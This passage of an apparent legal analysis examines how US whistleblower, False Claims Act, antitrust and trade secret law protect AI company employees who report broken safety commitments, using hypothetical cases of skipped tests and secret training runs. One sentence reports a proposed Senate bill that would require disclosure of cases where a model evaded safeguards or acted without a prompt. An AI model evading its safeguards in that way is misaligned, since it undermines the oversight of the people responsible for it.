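Congress was close to strengthening both statutes by early December 2026 but doesn't appear to have finished. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May. The House passed its own bill by voice vote on 20 July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains.

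The House took up the Senate's bill, with amendments, on 30 November, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). The bill won a voice vote, but its manager, Representative Glenn Grothman, objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the question, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). No later vote appears to be public. If the House passes an amended bill, the Senate will have to approve the changes before the president can sign it.

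The Senate's text, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), would make several changes that matter to AI workers:

- It protects an employee who refuses an order that would require her to break a law related to a federal contract.
- It protects contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees. An outside testing firm working on a federal contract could therefore qualify.
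- It covers former employees who made their report before they left.
- It stops companies from using an arbitration agreement to keep a retaliation claim out of court.
- It ends the exemption for intelligence work.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) has nearly the same provisions but keeps the intelligence exemption. Neither version adds broken promises or breaches of contract to what an employee can report.

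The bill would also close a loophole. Currently, a company may retaliate if a federal official orders it to, provided the order is mandatory and within the official's authority. Under the bill, no executive branch official would have the authority to request a reprisal.

That loophole became more important on 20 November, when President Trump signed an executive order requiring contractors to tell the White House at once when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold privileged information. The order doesn't mention employees, and the National Law Review concludes that it can't override their right to report wrongdoing to Congress. But no court has decided whether an instruction under the order could excuse retaliation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional",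 according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Until courts rule on it, reporting to an inspector general is probably safer than reporting to a congressional committee.

### How a broken promise becomes a false claim

A company that breaks a safety commitment violates the False Claims Act only if it lied about the breach, or misleadingly concealed it, to get federal money. Violators owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of at least $14,308 (as of 2025) for each false claim.

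The lie is usually about a contract term. Suppose a contract requires a developer to run certain tests before delivering a model, and to certify with each delivery that it has run them. If the developer certifies a test that nobody ran, the certificate is false. A false statement in the company's bid can also lead to liability under the Act, because it may have won the company the contract.

An invoice can also mislead without stating anything false. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many of the clinic's staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular treatments and types of staff. The Supreme Court held that such bills can be misleading half-truths if they leave out that the staff weren't qualified.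 A developer that bills an agency for a "fully evaluated model" could be in the same position. An invoice for only "software license, one year" would be much harder to call misleading because it contains no description of testing.

The company must also have known that its claim was false. Under the act, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth count as knowledge. A manager who suspects that nobody ran the test but signs the certificate without checking may therefore have knowingly made a false claim, unlike one who sincerely believes that another team ran it.

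Materiality is often the hardest part of a False Claims Act claim. The breach must matter to the government's decision to pay, rather than to a reasonable investor as in securities law. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Escobar*. A breach isn't necessarily material just because the agency has the right to refuse payment over it, or because the contract labels the term a condition of payment. The agency's behavior is better evidence. A safety test is probably material if the agency has rejected untested models before, and probably isn't if the agency keeps paying a developer that it knows skipped the test.

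This could be a serious problem for AI employees, because an agency that depends on a model may prefer an untested version to none. The developer could then show that the agency kept paying after learning that the version was untested.

Finally, the company has to ask for federal money or property. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 didn't request payment by signing it, so breaking its terms isn't in itself a false claim. A low contract price also limits damages. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Triple damages based on that price would not deter anyone, although the penalty for each false claim would still apply.

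### Suing for the government

An employee who knows about a false claim can sue on the government's behalf. She files the case under seal, keeping it secret, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and often gets much longer. If the department takes over, she normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If she continues alone and wins, she receives 25 to 30 percent.

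These private suits may be unconstitutional. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer and others of exaggerating how ill their Medicare patients were. The judge reasoned that a private person who sues for the government exercises the power of a federal officer without being properly appointed. Several appeals courts had already upheld such suits, partly because the government can step in and control them. The government and Zafirov appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in December 2025.

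If the Supreme Court agreed with the Florida judge, employees could lose their share of the money, but probably not their protection from retaliation. That protection is in section 3730(h) of the act, which lets an employee sue for harm she herself suffered. The Justice Department could still bring fraud cases based on her information.

Section 3730(h) protects efforts to stop false claims as well as lawsuits over them. Since Congress amended it in 2009, it has covered employees who raise objections with a supervisor or refuse to take part, according to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026). The law firm, which represents whistleblowers, won more than $819,000 for a client in one of the first trials under the amended section. The jury didn't have to find that he had planned a lawsuit or even heard of the False Claims Act.

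The employee's objection must concern fraud on the government. Courts have rejected many claims by employees who complained about broken rules but never connected them to a payment. Under this section, a report that the company skipped a test is weak, but it becomes strong if the employee adds that the company is billing the Energy Department for that test.

An employee of a contractor can often use both kinds of protection:

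| | Contractor statutes | False Claims Act, § 3730(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Employees, contractors and agents |
| What | Violations of law and serious waste or abuse related to federal contracts, or a specific public danger | Efforts to stop false claims for federal money |
| To whom | The listed recipients only | No fixed list; objections inside the company count |
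| Procedure | Inspector general within three years, then federal court | Federal court within three years |
| Causation | Contributing factor | But-for, in many courts |
| Remedies | Job back, back pay, other damages, legal fees | Job back, double back pay with interest, other damages, legal fees |

Section 3730(h) also covers contractors and agents, so a paid outside red-teamer could bring a claim under it. An unpaid red-teamer would have to argue that she was the company's agent.

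### Broken cybersecurity promises

No public settlement under the act appears to concern a skipped AI safety test. The closest cases are about cybersecurity, where companies have also promised the government precautions that it couldn't easily check.

Brian Markus joined Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, in 2014 to run its cybersecurity. Its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA required it to protect sensitive technical data. Markus said the company's systems fell far short of the requirements and that he refused to sign documents stating they complied. He reported the problem inside the company, which fired him in September 2015. He then sued under the False Claims Act.

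Aerojet argued that it had told the government it didn't fully comply, and that the government had awarded it contracts anyway. The judge let the case continue because the company might have disclosed only part of the problem. That reasoning is useful to AI employees because a developer could tell an agency that its testing was "ongoing" without saying that it had dropped the most important test. The Justice Department declined to take over Markus's case. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of the trial, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 percent.

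In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over government allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software while falsely claiming that the software met recognized security standards. The government said the claims were false whether or not anyone had ever hacked a machine, so the case, like the three invented ones, didn't depend on anyone having been harmed. A former manager, Erica Lenore, had brought the case, and her share was $1.9 million.

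Both companies settled without a finding that they had broken the law. Markus also had an advantage that AI employees usually lack, because he could compare the company's systems with a detailed federal list of security requirements. Pentagon contracts have for years included a standard cybersecurity clause that refers to this list. A tester at an AI company can make a similar comparison only if her company's contract specifies which safety tests it must run.

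### Which safety terms do federal AI contracts contain?

The public terms of federal AI contracts mostly concern subjects other than safety commitments. A July 2025 executive order requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the model doesn't meet those terms, the developer must pay to remove the model. No comparable rule appears to make a developer pay if it skips testing whether its model helps with biological weapons.

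Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 comes closer to covering safety. It tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in deciding who receives benefits, before using it, and to write contracts that allow this testing. But the duty falls on the agency, and the tests check whether the system works for its intended purpose. An agency could meet that duty without asking whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

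In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, proposed a standard AI clause for its main contracting program. The draft dealt mainly with control over government data, the use of American AI systems, neutrality, and the government's right to use a model for any lawful purpose. An employee might use such a clause to report that her company was secretly training on an agency's data, but it would rarely help her report that the company had skipped a test for weapons risks.

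The Pentagon spends more. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It left out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its Claude models.

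That dispute was about what the buyer may do with a model, such as using it for surveillance. If the Pentagon broke such a limit, the developer wouldn't be making a false claim. An employee who reported the breach would be reporting her company's customer, perhaps for an abuse of authority relating to a contract. Most of the text of the Pentagon agreements isn't public, so some may contain testing duties that only employees and officials have seen. An employee who suspects that her company broke a safety promise should therefore check what its contracts say, if she lawfully can.

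### A proposed duty to report and certify

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would give the Pentagon more information. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did.

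These contractors would have to describe their security practices and report serious incidents, such as the theft of model weights. Vincent adds that they would have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk and seven days to report other material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

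The bill's certificates would make some broken safety promises easier to report, though the bill wouldn't oblige a developer to keep those promises. Suppose a company tells the Pentagon that only 40 people can access a model's weights, and an engineer knows that 400 can. Each certificate that repeated the claim would be a new false statement to a government customer. If the company broke the bill's regulations, she could also report a violation of law related to a contract. She would have less to report if the company skipped a biological weapons test, unless the final regulations required information about testing.

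### Case A under two contracts

Suppose first that the developer in case A sells its chatbot to a federal agency under a contract that doesn't mention its safety framework. The agency gets the same untested model as everyone else. The tester probably can't show a false claim, because the developer never sought payment by telling the agency it had run the test. She would have a better argument if the developer's sales staff had given the agency the framework while bidding for the contract, and the developer already did not intend to follow it.

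The contractor statutes give her a little more protection. If skipping the test violated SB 53, she could report a violation of law, but she would have to show that it was related to the federal contract. It might be enough that the agency received the same model. She could also report a danger, though without earlier test results she would struggle to show that it was specific.

Now suppose the contract requires the developer to complete every test in its framework before it delivers a new model. The developer delivers the untested model, certifies that it has complied, and collects $10 million. The tester can point to a false certificate and a payment. If managers knew that nobody had run the test, the main dispute will be about materiality. She would want to show that the agency had asked about the test or delayed an earlier model because of it.

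The government could claim up to $30 million, plus penalties. Her share of the $30 million would be between $4.5 million and $9 million, depending partly on whether the Justice Department took over the case. The amount recovered could be much lower, since the developer would argue that the agency received a working model and lost very little.

She wouldn't have to win the fraud case to be protected from retaliation. If she reasonably believed that the certificate was false and objected to it, section 3730(h) would probably protect her. The contractor statutes would probably protect her too if she told one of the recipients they list.

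If the contract requires the developer to follow its framework "as amended", the developer can drop the test by changing the framework, but if the contract specifies the version from a particular date, the developer needs the agency's agreement to drop it. A developer that tells the agency it skipped the test may still be breaking the contract, but it is no longer lying about it.

### Cases B and C as contract fraud

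In case B, the agreement between the three rivals isn't a government contract, so breaking it doesn't make any claim for payment false. The cluster engineer would have to show that a training run in a data center was a specific danger to the public, and that is no easier to show under the contractor statutes than under New York law.

If the company ran the secret training on computing time that it had billed to a federal research contract, it charged the government for work it hadn't done. That would be an ordinary false claim, and her job may have given her the usage logs to prove it. The agreement with the rivals would matter only as a reason for the secrecy.

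A promise to the public about computing power, as in case C, has no government buyer either, so the company could give its safety team almost none without making a false claim. But suppose a federal agency had paid for safety research under a contract that reserved a stated amount of computing power for the project. If the company used that computing power for a commercial product and billed the agency as agreed, the researcher could report a false claim. Because the contract stated the amount, she wouldn't have to argue about what 20 percent meant.

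## Is breaking an agreement between rival developers a reportable wrong?

The engineer in case B has had a weak claim under nearly every law discussed so far, because her company broke a promise to two rivals rather than to customers, investors or a government agency. Breaking that promise is at most a breach of contract, which most whistleblower statutes don't treat as a violation of law. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be violating antitrust law. She could therefore have better protection for reporting that the agreement exists than for reporting that her company broke it.

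### What developers have agreed to

No agreement like the one in case B appears to be public. The known arrangements are looser, and few of them are promises from one developer to another.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the limits it had set. Each company made its own promises, and none gained a right to enforce another's.

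The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that helps its members share information about risks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Companies this cautious are unlikely to be coordinating a pause through the forum.

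In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that this step doesn't require competitors to coordinate. This also means that neither company owes the other anything, so if Anthropic removed its evaluators, OpenAI would have no claim against it.

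OpenAI signed agreements in November with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These agreements may well be binding contracts, but they are with the evaluators, not with Anthropic. An OpenAI employee who reported that the company had denied METR access would be reporting only a broken contract, unless the company had also misled the public about that access.

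### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The one-page document asks each company for internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" but that it isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four measures commits a company to delay a training run.

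The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and, according to the White House, agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines will make a broken promise easier to prove. An employee who knows in January that her company has no auditor can be certain that it missed the deadline, but missing it doesn't by itself break a law.

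Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law makes most of them join, and the SEC approves its rules. Without similar backing from Congress, the AI body's rules would bind its members only as far as they had agreed to be bound.

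### Why a breach usually isn't a violation of law

The agreement in case B could be a real contract, since each developer gives something up in return for the others doing the same. The rivals could then sue for what they lost. But the contract doesn't help the engineer under California's section 1102.5, because a private contract isn't a statute, rule or regulation. It is sensible to leave contracts out, because companies often break them by delivering late or not paying invoices, and few of those disputes concern the public.

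She has a better argument if the company never meant to wait. California's Civil Code makes people liable for deceit that harms someone, and its definition of deceit includes a promise made "without any intention of performing it". If her cluster's records show that managers had booked the chips for the run before they signed the agreement, she could argue that she was reporting a violation of the Civil Code. The company would answer that this part of the code only lets a victim claim damages, and it isn't clear that a court would accept her argument. Federal wire fraud is harder to argue because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a head start over a rival is probably neither.

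Her position changes if a law or an official order requires the company to keep its promise. This would happen most simply if the company repeated the promise to pause in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow.

A consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order, would also make a broken commitment reportable, because federal and California statutes make willful disobedience of a court order a crime. California's suit against OpenAI could end in such a decree. An employee who reported a breach would then be reporting a violation of law. But the decree would bind OpenAI and not its rivals, so it would be a poor substitute for a joint pause.

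An order from a regulator or the executive branch can have the same effect. Anthropic chose to limit an early version of its Mythos model to trusted partners. According to Just Security's article, the government later put export controls on Mythos and a more constrained model, Fable, for 18 days. Giving a foreign customer access during that period could have violated federal law, while doing so after the controls ended might have broken only the company's own plan.

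### Is an agreed pause illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

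Whether a pause is lawful would probably depend on what the developers agree to do. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pause as an agreement to restrict output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement with no other purpose. The firm considers an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down together.

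Two Supreme Court decisions explain the firm's caution. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), large oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to keep it from pushing down prices. The Court upheld their criminal convictions and said it made no difference that government officials might have known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers who agreed on a pause at one of the White House meetings therefore couldn't rely on the president's approval.

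In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers who say that racing each other makes AI dangerous make a similar argument.

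The developers do have a defense, because a restriction can be lawful if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, someone who sells a shop may promise the buyer not to open another one next door. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophic risk. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have stressed joint safety protocols and presented later releases only as a consequence of them.

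On that reasoning, a lot depends on whether the delay served a joint project, which case B leaves open. It did if the three developers were building a safety test together and agreed to wait until it was ready, but not if they only agreed to wait. Federal law also treats registered research ventures more leniently, though Holland & Knight considers that protection partial.

Antitrust officials sound less worried than the law firms. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. But the article notes that the agencies' best-known guidance, a 2014 statement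 on sharing cybersecurity information, doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, which makes an agreed pause the least legally certain kind of cooperation.

### The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act

The US Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (CAARA), in force since December 2020, protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, or of section 3, which extends the same ban to the District of Columbia and US territories. It also covers reports of other crimes committed along with a potential antitrust violation.

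The act protects contractors, subcontractors and agents as well as employees, so it could cover an embedded evaluator who came across an agreement between rivals. It covers reports to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list state officials, so an employee who told only California's attorney general would need state law to protect her.

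If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint. The contributing-factor standard applies. She can win her job back, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees, but the act doesn't provide double back pay or an award for the tip.

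The act doesn't protect anyone who "planned and initiated" the violation, so an executive who negotiated the pause couldn't use it, but an engineer who only runs the cluster could. It also excludes civil violations that aren't crimes.

That second exclusion is the main obstacle in case B. The statute makes every violation of section 1 a felony, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, but in practice the Justice Department brings criminal charges over secret price-fixing, rigged bids and divided markets, and handles more debatable agreements in civil court. A pause that three companies adopted because they feared an accident looks like a civil matter, if it is unlawful at all.

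The engineer doesn't have to prove a crime, however. According to Littler, an employment law firm, nobody has to be prosecuted. The conduct has to be a crime if her report is accurate, and she has to reasonably believe that it is one. She could argue that three competitors secretly agreed to hold back what they make, and that *Socony* was a criminal case about holding back supply. The company would reply that the oil companies wanted higher prices, and that the country's chief antitrust prosecutor has spoken favorably of safety cooperation. Her claim is arguable, but it would be rash to give up a job relying on it. The claim would be weaker still if the Justice Department had reviewed the pause and said it wouldn't object.

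Section 1102.5 is safer for an engineer in California. It covers violations of federal statutes such as the Sherman Act, whether criminal or civil. She needs only a reasonable belief that the pause broke antitrust law, and she can report it to any government agency.

### Reporting the agreement or reporting the breach

Suppose she writes to her manager, "We promised two competitors we'd hold this run, and we started it on Monday." The company could argue that neither act protects her, because she has reported only a broken promise. She would have a much better chance of protection if she wrote, "We agreed with two competitors to hold back training, and I think that's an illegal agreement," even though the facts are almost the same.

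The engineer can still report the agreement after her company has broken it by starting the run. A conspiracy under section 1 of the Sherman Act is complete once the competitors agree, and cartel members often cheat on each other. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a company can withdraw by acting against the agreement in a way meant to reach the other members. A secret training run isn't a withdrawal of this kind because it is hidden from them.

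But she has to believe what she writes. If she messaged colleagues for months saying the pause was right, the company will use those messages to argue that she never thought it was illegal. That argument isn't conclusive, since someone can think a pause is both wise and unlawful. It is stronger if she learned about antitrust law only from her lawyer, after the company had dismissed her.

Reporting the agreement as an antitrust violation may also defeat her purpose. She wants her company to keep its promise, but she would be telling the authorities that the promise was illegal. If they agreed, they would try to end the pause for all three developers. The rivals also couldn't enforce the agreement, because courts won't order a company to carry out an agreement that violates antitrust law.

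### The proposed exemption

Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since both could shield them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's top lobbyist said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver.

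The most developed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce one of the risks it lists. These include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before the delay began, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

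The exemption would be a defense, so the companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even then, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase overall risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

A Just Security article by advisers to the bill's sponsors argues that agency guidance wouldn't be enough because it can't stop private plaintiffs or state-law claims. This is a good point about pauses in particular, since an official's assurances in a speech are no defense when a competitor sues for triple damages. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

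Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in this year's defense bill at one stage of the negotiations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December. It isn't clear whether the final text will include the exemption.

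The Schiff-Banks bill would make it easier for developers to agree on a pause, but it wouldn't oblige them to keep one or protect employees. If the three developers in case B had met the bill's conditions, their agreement would be lawful under federal antitrust law. An engineer who knew this could no longer claim to be reporting an antitrust violation, and her company's secret run would still be only a broken promise. But if the company's notice to the Justice Department said it would hold back a run it had already secretly started, the company may have committed the crime of lying to a federal agency, and section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting that.

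## Is an employee protected who tells a rival developer, a verification body or the press?

The engineer in case B may care more about warning the two rivals than telling a prosecutor, because the rivals are holding back their own training runs. But US whistleblower statutes almost never protect a report to a competitor. They also rarely protect reports to private evaluators or the press, even when they would protect the same report to a regulator.

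If the tester in case A works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer, skipping the promised test violated SB 53. Section 1102.5 then protects her if she tells the state's attorney general, but not if she sends the same message to a friend at a rival company.

### Who the statutes let her tell

| Statute | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5 | Someone with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
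| SB 53, § 1107.1 | The same, but the colleague must be a covered employee | The attorney general or a federal authority |
| New York § 740 | A supervisor | A public body, usually after she has told her employer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A supervisor, or someone working for the employer who can investigate misconduct | A federal agency or Congress |
| Dodd-Frank | Nobody | The SEC |
| Federal contractor statutes | A manager or other employee responsible for dealing with misconduct | Inspectors general, congressional auditors, Congress, contract officials, law enforcement and courts |
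| Antitrust (CAARA) | The same as Sarbanes-Oxley | A federal agency or Congress |
| False Claims Act | No fixed list | No fixed list |

None of these lists includes a competitor, a private evaluator or a journalist. The False Claims Act has no such list, but it covers only "lawful acts" to stop fraud on the government, so it wouldn't excuse giving trade secrets to a rival.

It is also unclear which officials count as recipients. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether "Attorney General" in section 1107.1 means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first doubt is minor, because the section also lets covered employees use a hotline run by California's attorney general. The second, which LawAI shares, is more serious. A covered employee who wants to warn her senator about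 a danger should also warn the attorney general.

Under Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024), the tester would still have a claim if she told a rival and her managers fired her because they feared she would also tell the attorney general. She would need evidence of that fear, such as an email between the managers.

An employee who tells a rival developer doesn't make that disclosure safe by also telling the attorney general. The company would say that it fired her for the leak. It would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her even without her report to the state. A confidential message to a competitor might well be enough to prove that.

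### What she risks by telling a rival

The company could sue her as well as fire her. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The date and size of the training run in case B probably qualify, since rivals could use them to predict the company's next release. The fact that nobody ran a test, as in case A, is less likely to qualify, but the company's test methods and earlier results easily could.

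The company could ask for an injunction and damages. If she acted willfully and maliciously, a court could award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount.

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023), prosecutors must show that the engineer intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and that she intended to harm the owner or knew she would. An engineer who wanted only to save the pause has a good defense. It would be weaker if she had applied for a job at the rival, or knew that her message would lead the rival to restart its own training.

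The rival takes a risk too, because the same statute covers anyone who knowingly receives a stolen trade secret. In 2018, Uber gave the self-driving car company Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle claims that Uber had acquired Waymo's secrets through a former Waymo engineer. A cautious rival might send a whistleblower's message straight to her employer's lawyers to show that it hadn't used the information.

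The employee's confidentiality agreement probably covers more than trade secrets, and the company could sue her for breach of contract without proving that the information had any economic value. SB 53's ban on silencing agreements doesn't stop the company from forbidding her to tell competitors.

Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty, which generally forbids them to help a competitor while employed. The company would argue that the engineer helped its competitors by telling them when to speed up their own development, though she could respond that she was only holding the company to its commitment.

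### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The federal immunity for whistleblowers, section 1833(b) of title 18, protects an individual from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law in either of two situations:

- She discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, and does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
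- She discloses it in a document that she files under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

This immunity doesn't cover telling a rival company, which is neither an official nor an attorney. Writing to the rival's general counsel would probably fail too, even though the text says "an attorney" rather than "her attorney". The engineer would want the lawyer to tell the rival's managers, so her purpose would not be solely to report a violation. The immunity doesn't cover telling foreign officials either, so an employee in California who sends a secret to the EU's AI Office can't rely on it, even though the office invites such reports.

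The words "directly or indirectly" allow the employee to use a go-between. They might cover an evaluator who agrees to pass a confidential report to the attorney general, but they are very unlikely to cover a competitor that reads the secret first.

Most reports of broken promises don't meet the requirement that the employee suspect a violation of law. The tester in case A can meet it, since she suspects a violation of SB 53 and doesn't have to be right. An engineer who complains only that her company broke its promise to two rivals can't meet it, whoever receives the complaint. She could if she sincerely suspected that the agreement violated antitrust law and reported it to an official for that reason.

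The rule on sealed filings doesn't mention a violation of law, so in principle it could cover a secret that reveals only a broken promise. But an employee needs a case in which to file the document, and she usually doesn't have one if her only complaint is a broken promise. A separate provision lets an employee use the secret in court under seal, but only if she is suing over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law.

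The immunity covers any individual, including an unpaid red-teamer, so it is broader in that respect than most whistleblower laws. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it sues.

The immunity doesn't excourse unlawful access to the information, such as hacking, and it doesn't expressly bar a claim for breach of contract. The employee may also have to prove that she qualifies for it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. He said he did this to pursue claims about unlawful practices. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or how he had used them. An employee is therefore much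 safer taking only the pages that show a violation.

Another risk is that section 1102.5 makes an exception for employers who punish trade secret leaks, though FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1 contains no such exception. A covered employee who has to include secret test results in her report should therefore rely on both sections and send the report to the attorney general, since both allow reports to that office.

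### Evaluators inside the company

Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect a tester who reports a skipped test to an outside evaluator, even one working inside the company, as OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to allow. The section covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the tester, or to "another employee" who can investigate or correct the violation. METR, one of OpenAI's evaluators, isn't a government agency, and its staff normally don't fit either of the other categories, though they would understand the report better than most officials.

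Two federal statutes give the tester a slightly better argument. The Sarbanes-Oxley provision includes any "person working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct, and CAARA uses similar words. A tester whose contract gives her that authority might qualify, but the more independent she is, the harder it is to argue that she works for the company.

A developer could settle the question by naming the evaluator as a recipient in its internal reporting process. SB 53 requires that process to be "reasonable" and doesn't say that the company's employees must run it. A report to the evaluator would then be a report to the company. Without such an arrangement, the tester should send her manager the same message, so that at least one recipient is on the statute's list.

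If the company authorized its staff to discuss confidential work with the evaluator, the tester hasn't breached her confidentiality agreement by mentioning the skipped test. But that authorization doesn't protect her from being fired for what she says.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under agreements with developers. Unlike a private evaluator, it is a government agency, so section 1102.5 would cover a report to it that a developer violated SB 53, and the trade secret immunity could apply.

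### Auditors and verification organizations

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on private verification. The first, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations, and they may take payment from the developers they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

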